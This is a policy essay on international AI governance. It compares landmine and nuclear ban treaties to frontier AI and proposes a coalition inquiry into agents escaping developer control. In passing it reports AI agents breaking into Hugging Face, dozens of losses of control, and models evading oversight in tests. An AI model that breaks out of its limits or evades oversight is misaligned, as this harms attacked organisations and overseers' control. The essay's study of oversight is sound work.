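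In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty banning the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out. Even so, legal trade in these mines almost stopped, and several non-members, including China, India and the United States, announced limits on exports. In most years since the mid-2000s, researchers have found new use of the mines by fewer than five governments.

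American policy shows how hard it is to credit the treaty with this. Congress suspended exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Evidence about injured civilians, however, helped the suspension's sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, make the case for it. American forces have hardly used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. President Bill Clinton refused to sign the treaty because he wanted to keep mines in Korea, but he promised to join by 2006 if the military found alternatives. His successor, George W. Bush, dropped the promise.

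Barack Obama restricted antipersonnel mines again in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020 and Joe Biden restored them in 2022. A government indifferent to the treaty would have had little reason to bring its policy so close to the treaty's terms, as Obama and Biden did. But stigma did not stop Biden from approving the supply of these mines to Ukraine in 2024, when Ukraine needed them.

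The political scientist Adam Bower argued in a 2017 book that the mine ban treaty had changed what governments considered acceptable, including some that had not joined. Sceptics can answer that the governments that gave up mines were mostly those that needed them least. Russia, which never joined, has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. The treaty seems to have made mines harder to justify in peacetime and hard to buy anywhere, but it has not stopped a government that makes its own mines and is determined to use them.

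The mine ban treaty has no inspectorate, and much of what is known about countries outside it comes from Landmine Monitor. Campaigners for the ban set up the Monitor in 1998, and it has reported every year since 1999. Its researchers track the use, production and trade of mines in countries inside and outside the treaty, drawing on official statements, fieldwork and the press. Landmine Monitor 2024 found new use by Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, none of which is a member. It also recorded 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2023.

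The Monitor favors countries joining the treaty, and it receives funding from several governments that support the treaty. Its counts also miss unreported casualties. But it has covered the same questions for more than 25 years, so readers can easily see when a government resumes using mines. Nobody has published a comparable yearly account of what each leading AI developer discloses and refuses to disclose to international bodies.

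### The European withdrawals of 2025

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland followed in April. All five gave formal notice that summer, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, after the six-month wait the treaty requires. Ukraine could not do the same, because a country's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

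Critics can fairly say that the treaty held the five countries that left only while they felt safe. Its supporters can point out that all five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and that more than 160 countries remain. The five governments did not dispute what mines do to civilians, but decided that they could no longer do without a weapon that Russia was using.

AI rules could come under the same pressure. If European governments restricted a kind of model because of the UN panel's findings, and American or Chinese companies kept selling it elsewhere, European companies would complain that they were losing business. Their governments might then drop the restriction without disputing the findings.

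### The nuclear prohibition treaty

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the TPNW. No NATO country has joined either, nor have Australia, Japan or South Korea. Williams's claim that no ally of a nuclear-armed state has joined is slightly too strong, because the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, and Kazakhstan, which belongs to a Russian-led alliance, are both members. In 2022 Biden and President Emmanuel Macron of France jointly declared that the treaty "does not reflect the increasingly challenging international security environment".

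The nuclear-armed states have not cut their spending either. ICAN, which campaigns for the ban, estimated that they spent more than $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, about 11% more than in 2023.

Investors have responded more. In 2018 the Dutch civil service pension fund ABP said it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. Its criteria for excluding a product included whether a worldwide treaty aimed to eliminate it, so the TPNW plausibly contributed to the decision. But Norway's sovereign wealth fund was already excluding such companies more than a decade before the treaty.

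Campaigners at ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX count the banks, funds and insurers that finance nuclear weapons companies. Their reports listed 338 in 2021 and 287 in early 2024, but the total finance they counted rose from about $685 billion to about $820 billion, partly because share prices rose. The companies did not run short of money. Most of them also sell many other products, and governments pay for the weapons whoever owns the shares. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some European investors have relaxed their limits on weapons makers.

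### What surveys show about public support

In an experiment published in the Journal of Politics in 2022, the political scientists Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons asked a representative sample of 1,219 Americans about joining the treaty. They randomly assigned some to first read arguments like those the US government had made against the treaty, or information about what other people thought. About two-thirds of those who saw no criticism supported joining, and the negative messages lowered support.

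The same researchers surveyed 1,333 people in Japan and found that about 75% wanted their country to join the treaty. Official arguments and social pressure did not turn that majority against it. In the Netherlands, Michal Onderco and colleagues found that support depended heavily on whether nuclear-armed states or NATO allies would join too.

These are good measures of how people respond when a researcher describes the treaty to them. They are weaker evidence that the public would punish a government for staying out, because few voters think about the treaty at elections. The American and Japanese experiments also tested whether criticism reduces support, not whether the humanitarian evidence had created it. Japan has remained outside the treaty despite the large majority in favour.

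### Whether stigma can work without the nuclear powers

Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban treaty never expected the nuclear powers to join early. World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working* explained that campaigners want to strengthen the stigma against nuclear weapons and hope this will make it harder for governments that keep them to use them. On this view, the number of member states is the wrong measure of the treaty's success.

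The supporters' best recent evidence is a November 2022 statement in which the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The G20 includes six nuclear-armed states, including Russia. The treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier. However, Russia had been making nuclear threats over Ukraine all year, and governments could have objected to those without any treaty.

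Williams describes the argument as one about theories of change, or how an action is supposed to produce a result. American governments of both parties have held that disarmament will come in steps, as countries become more secure. The treaty's supporters think that making the weapons illegitimate can come first. Williams objects that this puts pressure mainly on democracies, where campaigners can influence voters and parliaments, while Russia and China expand their arsenals. Yet she accepts that the treaty has some political force, since she warns that Washington would be wrong to ignore it because doing so could weaken the protection the United States offers its allies.

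The supporters' theory is hard to test because they can always say that stigma needs more time. World Politics Review acknowledged doubts about whether the taboo on nuclear use is weakening, citing Russian threats and an Israeli minister's suggestion of dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza. A fair test would be whether leaders face consequences for such remarks at home or abroad. So far the treaty has given critics of nuclear weapons a legal standard to cite, but there is little sign that it has changed the plans of any nuclear-armed state.

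Stigma would be harder still to apply to frontier AI, because hospitals and schools use the same models that might help an attacker, whereas landmines and nuclear weapons are only weapons. A campaign would have a better chance of stigmatising a practice, such as releasing a model without letting outsiders test it.

### What governments did with the UN panel's findings

On 1 July 2026, Yoshua Bengio said science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times (*Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*). The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later.

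The United Nations counted more than 3,000 participants at the meeting, with delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gave figures of over 4,200 people and more than 170 countries. On either count, the meeting drew many governments that take no part in other major discussions on AI.

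The Dialogue does not negotiate agreements. It ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, who in 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw governments converging in four areas:

- AI has great promise, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
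- Developers and governments must respect human rights, and especially protect children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four mentions catastrophic harm, biological weapons or loss of control, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include "red lines", among them a prohibition on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The areas of convergence include no such prohibition. The initiatives that the Secretary-General announced or promoted concerned child safety, help for countries with less technology, and AI's effect on the environment.

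The consultation before the meeting helps explain this. The organisers received 1,532 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A government without computing power or trained staff has good reason to want those before it worries about frontier models it cannot examine. The priorities overlap, since a country needs skilled people to judge whether a model is safe.

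The submissions are not a representative survey. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). They arrived by 30 April, two months before the panel published its report, so the rankings cannot show how governments responded to it. If the organisers ask the same question before the next Dialogue, a change in the governments' ranking would be some evidence that the panel had influenced their priorities.

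In Geneva, delegations mostly used the report to support what they already wanted. The European Union, which had adopted its AI Act two years earlier, said the panel would provide "a factual baseline" for policymakers (European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). Its statement praised the panel's independence but cited no specific finding. A speaker at a press appearance cited the panel when calling for sustained investment in governments' capacity, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on "Bridging AI Divides" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026)).

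There is some evidence that the report widened the discussion. Tanner and colleagues report that, at a private meeting of officials and experts later that month, some participants said it had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. The remarks are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether those who welcomed the change had helped bring it about.

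Aneja and Gupta doubt that governments need more evidence. They argue that researchers and campaigners have documented many of AI's harms for years, and that the Dialogue has no authority to make anyone act on them. Their argument is persuasive for harms such as deepfake abuse, but less so for biological misuse or loss of control, where experts still disagree about the size of the danger.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) similarly concluded that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, and that helping other countries agree on common baselines, such as comparable ways to classify risks, is more promising. American and Chinese companies selling in those countries might then have to meet the same requirements in all of them, even if their own governments had not agreed.

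### Traces in law

California is the best-documented case of the Safety Report affecting developers whose national government did not endorse its latest edition. According to Tanner and colleagues, SB 53's reporting rules draw on both the Safety Report and California's own expert report. In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as an attempt to implement the state experts' recommendations. Legislative staff also quoted the Safety Report's passage on the evidence dilemma while lawmakers were considering the bill. The law applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

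In February 2024, almost a year before the Safety Report's first full edition came out, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill that already covered mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then appointed the experts whose work led to SB 53. The Safety Report therefore probably helped Wiener's supporters argue for a second attempt, rather than giving them the idea of regulating these risks.

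The evidence also did not determine how strict the law would be. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal models confidential. Anthropic supported the resulting bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while more demanding proposals failed. A finding that developers control most of the test data would, if anything, have been a reason to keep the audits.

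An Illinois bill shows how ideas from such a report can spread without a citation. Its findings warn of "malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*). The Safety Report also uses these two categories. However, the passage closely matches one in SB 53, so the bill's drafters could have copied it from California without reading the Safety Report.

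At the federal level, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill on frontier AI has no findings between its title and its definitions in which to cite anything (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)), so the lack of a citation is weak evidence of what its drafters had read.

The Safety Report may also have influenced Chinese law. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and affect how officials track risks. They did not publicly identify a provision. If they are right, the report has reached Chinese developers through the law, although none of them commented on its draft.

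### Company policies and court cases

The leading developers' safety policies cover many of the same dangers as the Safety Report, but that is poor evidence that the report influenced them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the report's first full edition. Bengio's team has drawn on what developers publish, so some of the influence ran from the developers to the report.

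The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a more promising route, because it helps companies comply with binding law. Meta refused to sign the code. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it, so the drafters probably knew the Safety Report well, but he could have given them much the same advice if he had never written the report.

In court, either report could help show that a company should have foreseen a danger. The law firm Hogan Lovells called the Safety Report a "litigation risk map", partly because it discusses the gap between how models behave in tests and in real use. OpenAI commented on the 2026 draft, so it would struggle to argue that it had never heard of that gap. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls foreseeable, would be an obvious place to try this argument. No court appears to have relied on either report so far.

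### The change of tone in autumn 2026

In February 2026 the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI in pursuit of what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) called "real AI sovereignty". By November the president had conceded that parts of AI needed careful management, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators more freedom to publish. The concession and the promises came after the UN panel's report and fit its findings on risk and on developers' control of evidence.

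But much of the change began earlier. Anthropic published its results on Mythos in April. Trump signed the order on early access to models with advanced hacking abilities on 2 June, a month before the panel reported. That same month, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing and independent audits of frontier models, and for government power to block unsafe ones. The panel cannot have prompted the essay, which came out before its report. In *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*, Kumari observed that the UN report echoed the essay.

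Within three weeks after the panel's report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack gave officials and executives a much more immediate reason for concern than a review of published research did. A company facing investigations and lawsuits also has an interest in promising outside scrutiny, whatever it thinks of the UN. The two events were so close together that their effects cannot be separated by timing alone.

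The reports may have contributed in a less direct way. A minister who had read that models can evade oversight in laboratory tests could recognise the Hugging Face attack as part of a pattern rather than dismiss it as one company's mistake. Internal memos or interviews with officials might show whether that happened, as Williams's interviews showed what American officials thought of the nuclear conferences.

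The subject of a policy change can also suggest what prompted it. The summer's incidents mostly involved hacking, and so did the June order. If Washington next tightened its policy on biological misuse, where there has been no comparable public incident, the reports would become a more convincing explanation and the attack on Hugging Face a less convincing one. Even then, officials might have acted on the confidential tests that developers share with the US government.

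## How could states set up and run such a process?

The UN panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Governments therefore had some findings on the break-in before the 2027 annual report. But the panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and earlier research. It could not answer the questions METR had agreed not to examine, such as who at OpenAI understood the warnings.

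States that want an inquiry to collect its own evidence could widen the UN panel's mandate, ask the General Assembly for a new body, form a coalition of middle powers, or pay independent experts to do the work. Middle powers are countries with diplomatic and economic weight that do not host the leading developers.

### Four possible hosts

| Host | Speed | Money | Access to evidence | Who can block it | Military AI |
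|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | About two months for a brief | UN's existing resources, donations | Published work and what companies volunteer | A majority in the General Assembly | Outside its mandate |
| New General Assembly inquiry | Six months or more to get started | UN budget or donations | Interviews and requests, without power to compel | A majority in the General Assembly | Only if the resolution includes it |
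| Middle-power coalition | A month or two to get started | Members' budgets | Members' testing institutes and laws | Members can leave, and Washington can restrict access to models | Possible, but members will guard their own secrets |
| Expert-led body | Weeks to get started | Donations | Public sources and what developers allow | Donors and developers | Possible from public sources |

The UN panel made no recommendations in its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, and gave no probability for a severe loss of control. It was less restrained in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), where it declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude mainly from one incident, especially as the panel also wrote that the immediate lesson was a failure of basic cybersecurity.

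The panel has little money. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Secretary-General to provide the panel's secretariat "within existing resources" and allows donors to make voluntary contributions. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in the session that opens in September 2027. Supporters could then ask the Assembly to let the panel collect new evidence, but opponents could also try to narrow its mandate.

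The Assembly can also create a new investigative body. In December 2016 it set one up to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. Russia opposed this but had no veto in the Assembly, unlike in the Security Council, where it later vetoed the North Korea sanctions panel. The Secretary-General named the Syria body's first head the following July. The Assembly's panel on nuclear war also waited about seven months for its members, so an AI inquiry approved in early 2027 would probably not start work before the autumn.

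A new resolution could include military AI, but that would probably lose it votes. The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* encourages states to keep assessing what military AI means for peace and security. It leaves that assessment to states and to dialogue between them, which is much easier for a defence ministry to accept than an investigator's request for records.

A coalition could start sooner, and some members would have useful powers. If the European Commission took part, it could use the AI Act to demand documents from developers that sell in Europe and to appoint experts to evaluate their models. It would have to keep trade secrets confidential, but it could publish its conclusions. Britain has the most experienced government testers. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the American testing centre's budget at about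 $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's.

But money does not guarantee access. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the British institute (*UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, Reuters in The Business Times, September 2026). The American government could also cut off foreign testers, as it did for 18 days in June.

Some supporters of a coalition doubt that it would have much influence. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, a policy adviser said that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the necessary chips (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). This is a serious objection to a coalition that wants to stop developers, but an inquiry needs much less leverage because it can interview former employees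 and test released models without stopping anyone. Another speaker in Ottawa said that staff at several American developers wanted middle powers to step in, which suggests that some of them might talk to an inquiry.

An expert-led body would be the quickest option to set up, but it would also be the easiest to stop. Campaigners have run Landmine Monitor for more than 25 years without any government's permission, but they could gather evidence by sending researchers to minefields. Researchers need an AI company's consent to see inside it, and a company that dislikes their report can refuse them access next time. The researchers would also lack the UN's immunity from subpoenas, so they could not promise witnesses confidentiality.

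The most practical choice for 2027 is probably a coalition inquiry that publishes its evidence. The UN panel can only review existing research, which would include a published inquiry, and it could then tell all 193 member states how far to trust the findings. The inquiry and the panel would need different members, or the panel's review would add little. The inquiry would also need members from outside Europe, since North Korea's dismissal of the sanctions monitoring team showed how easily a government can reject findings from a group of American allies.

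### What governments and others have proposed

Finland and Norway have come closest to assembling such a coalition. On 21 September, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They represent 20 countries, not the 22 given in press reports, because two of the leaders are Finnish and one heads the European Commission. The countries include Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. No leader from Latin America, Britain, France, the United States or China signed.

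The signatories want developers to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could verify claims about AI. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body within the UN, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN connection, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and G20 will take it up. These proposals do not yet provide evaluators with a date, a budget or a model to test.

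British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Under the plan in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, developers would disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage those risks. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. That offer may help an inquiry more than the compact, because Britain can carry it out without anyone else's agreement.

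The G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Politico's sources described Burnham's approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", but said few people knew what form the compact would take. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, so a compact that Washington can accept may have to leave out any requirement for companies to show outsiders their records.

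*The Essential Convergence*, a report by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, offers a register of dangerous incidents and common testing standards. It was launched in Geneva on 6 July with the Red Cross federation and two Geneva foundations. The report found that countries as different as the United States, China, India and Brazil were already adopting compatible safeguards, and it proposed a compact on extreme risks instead of a global regulator, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China*. It also suggested that countries without frontier models use their markets, minerals and government purchasing as leverage. For example, a health ministry could refuse to buy a model whose developer had not answered an inquiry's questions.

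The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested that countries treat models as high-risk above a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 training operations (ICT4Peace). By Jared Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below that threshold. An inquiry would do better to choose models by what they can do in tests.

The OECD has made the most progress on a format for incident reports. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, told a meeting in New Delhi in February that a common reporting framework was in preparation and could grow into an international response centre, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). If an inquiry used the OECD's format, companies would have fewer different forms to fill in and less excuse for delay.

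China's World AI Cooperation Organization offers little for evidence-gathering so far. Its founding agreement commits it to promoting AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no testing, incident reports or data-sharing. The organization could still become a way to reach Chinese developers. Kazakhstan signed both the agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian call, so countries can support both.

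The most detailed design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), predates the UN panel. It sets out the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's plan for a council of 40 states, a committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups, each about the size of the committee. Nobody on the expert committee could have direct ties to a government or company, but each working group could include up to three people with industry ties. The British institute would help lead the group on capabilities and risks.

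The part of Morse and colleagues' plan most relevant to gathering evidence is an industry council that would meet at least three times a year. They thought companies might share more if the meetings were regular, but did not test this. The UN did not adopt the council, but the panel may consult outside experts informally, so it could arrange such meetings without a new resolution. After the September brief, the Secretary-General encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

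### One inquiry, step by step

Suppose a coalition wants to know how often AI agents escaped their developers' control in 2026 and what the companies did about it. Ten months is a realistic target for completing the inquiry. Michael Kirby's commission on North Korea took just under a year.

| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Sponsors agree the questions, appoint commissioners, hire staff and ask companies to preserve records |
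| 3 | The inquiry opens its call for evidence and sends its first requests |
| 4–7 | Staff interview witnesses and study records while institutes run tests |
| 8 | Commissioners draft the findings |
| 9 | Companies reply and security reviewers check the text |
| 10 | The inquiry publishes |
| Every six months after that | It issues an update |

An inquiry that began in January 2027 could therefore publish its findings about a month before the Manchester summit. They would not be ready for the UN's Global Dialogue in May, but the inquiry could report there on which companies had answered its first letters.

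The sponsors would first write a mandate with a few questions that evidence can answer: how often agents got past the limits their developers had set, what harm they did, what staff had noticed beforehand, and whether the developer has fixed the cause. The mandate would cover Chinese as well as American companies and state the standard of proof. It would leave policy to governments, because at the Nayarit conference on nuclear weapons, the chair's call for a treaty gave absent states a reason to dismiss the facts as well.

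The public call for evidence would run for about six weeks. The most valuable replies may come from organisations that AI agents have attacked, such as Hugging Face and the operators of the Australian government portal. The inquiry would also write to website owners directly, since many will not know that the visitor they blocked was an AI agent.

Every developer would get the same two-part data request. Within two weeks, the developer would say whether it has records of agents escaping control and how many cases it has counted. Within six weeks, it would list the cases, with the date, the model involved, the safeguards in place and the harm done for each. A company could get one extension if it gave a reason. California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, so at least one company should be able to answer the first part quickly. Companies would need to use the same definition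 of a case, because otherwise one that counts every blocked web request will look worse than one that counts only break-ins.

Confidential witnesses need a separate channel, with staff who do not deal with the companies. Those staff would store names separately from testimony and record only the details they need. They would also have to tell witnesses plainly that a coalition country can shield the inquiry's files from its own courts but cannot protect an employee in San Francisco from a lawsuit. Witnesses should get independent legal advice before they hand over anything, and some will be better off going to California's attorney general.

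Meanwhile, at least two national institutes would run the same tests separately. They could give released models a task in a sealed practice network, forbid a particular shortcut, and count how often each model used it. The inquiry would publish an outline of the test plan first, so that nobody could later choose the most dramatic result. Including an open-weight model would let other countries repeat part of the work. The tests could show whether a developer's explanation was plausible, though they would not reproduce what an unreleased model did inside a company. If OpenAI blamed one faulty setting, and other companies' models broke out of the practice network with that setting corrected, the explanation would look incomplete.

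Each company would then have three weeks to propose corrections to the passages about it and request cuts on security grounds. The commissioners would decide which corrections to accept, and would print the company's reply beside any finding it still disputed.

Each important claim in the published report would carry its label, and an annex would list every request that a company or government refused. If the US and UK governments declined to share their own test results, readers should know that the developers were not solely responsible for the missing evidence.

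The UN panel has set a good example on updates. It published its September brief as an "advance unedited version" and will post later versions at the same address and list the earlier ones. An inquiry could also include a short note with each new version on what changed and why, so that a minister who quoted the first version can see whether the quotation still holds.

### Staff and cost

Kirby's nine staff would be too few for an AI inquiry. Reading company records takes technical skill, and the records can overwhelm a small team, as METR and Redwood's investigators found at OpenAI. A team of 24 would be more realistic, with perhaps eight engineers and data analysts, six interviewers, four lawyers, two security specialists and four people for translation and administration.

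At $200,000 a year each, those 24 people would cost about $4 million for ten months. Another $2 million might cover tests and computing, and a further $2 million might cover travel, hearings and secure offices. I estimate the total at roughly $8 million, which is about a tenth of the British institute's yearly budget and which twenty countries could easily share. It would be harder to find eight engineers who understand frontier models and do not depend on a developer for their next job.

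### Findings that could help an attacker

An inquiry into dangerous capabilities could end up publishing dangerous instructions, and the simplest protection is not to collect them. To judge whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory, the commissioners need to know how the trial was designed and how many people succeeded, but not the steps that worked. Researchers can also work with harmless stand-ins, as Hong and colleagues did.

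Cyber findings usually become safer to publish with time. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. An inquiry could do the same, and could privately warn a developer about a way around its model's safeguards. This does not work for an open-weight model, because people who have already downloaded it will still have the unfixed copy. In that case, the inquiry could publish how often an attack succeeded without describing the method.

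Details of how to make a pathogen more dangerous would have to stay secret indefinitely, because no company can issue a fix for a biological method. If anyone holds these details, it should be a few national institutes with secure facilities. The UN would be a poor place for them because its files are immune from court orders but not from spies, and it would be hard to justify showing a secret annex to some member states and not others.

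Someone also has to decide what is too dangerous to publish. Developers have an incentive to call embarrassing details dangerous, and investigators have an incentive to keep their best evidence in the report. Three security reviewers from different countries, who had no part in writing the findings, could hear both sides and decide. They would remove a passage only if it gave an attacker meaningful help beyond what was already public. They could remove details of methods but would have to leave the conclusions in, and the report would give the number and subject of the passages removed.

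Suppose the inquiry found that a model had written a working attack on hospital software. The public version could give the type of flaw, how many attempts the model made, how many succeeded, and whether the software's maker had fixed the flaw. The attack code would go to the maker and perhaps to national cybersecurity agencies. A government could still judge how serious the finding was, and outside experts could check the finding once the flaw was fixed.

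### What developers offered in autumn 2026

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. Governments could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. IBTimes UK also listed auditing among his proposals. These measures go well beyond what the UN panel can ask for, but an American law would not necessarily give a foreign evaluator any access.

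OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported. Somebody would have to judge those safeguards, and an international body could ask to be involved. Altman and Brockman's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, would also need checking. Outsiders cannot run that test without access to the model, and Kaplan has warned that developers could easily game it.

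Neither proposal commits a company to answer an international inquiry. The commissioners could test the offers by making specific requests. They might ask Anthropic to admit two evaluators from coalition countries for a month, with access to records on agents that escaped control and a right to publish without approval. They could ask OpenAI for the evidence it would use to show that its safeguards were adequate. The commissioners would record any refusal in the annex with the company's reason, which might be a good one. For example, American export controls could prevent a company from showing a model to foreigners.

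### How absent parties could join later

The Finnish-Norwegian call remains open for other leaders to sign. An inquiry could also let states join later, provided that it sets the rules for joining late before anyone knows which states will do so.

A government that joins in the second year should not have to endorse the first report. It could attach a signed dissent and name experts for the next round, but it could not reopen old findings without new evidence or gain a veto that earlier members lacked. Morse and colleagues warned that leaving out the leading AI countries would significantly undermine a panel's credibility. That is a good reason to keep places open for American and Chinese experts, but not to delay the work until they join.

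Companies need an even simpler way to start cooperating. A developer that refused in March should be able to send its records in September, and the next update would change its entry from "refused" to "supplied" and revise any finding that the records affected. The old version would stay online, because otherwise a company could wait for a critical report, release only the data that helped its case and appear to have cooperated all along.

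Governments could also join for only one subject. Jacob Helberg of the State Department has seen possible benefits in working with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks, so the United States could exchange incident reports with the coalition while staying out of its work on loss of control. The coalition would learn less than it wants, but it could compare American reports with its members' own and perhaps notice the same agent or method of attack in several countries.
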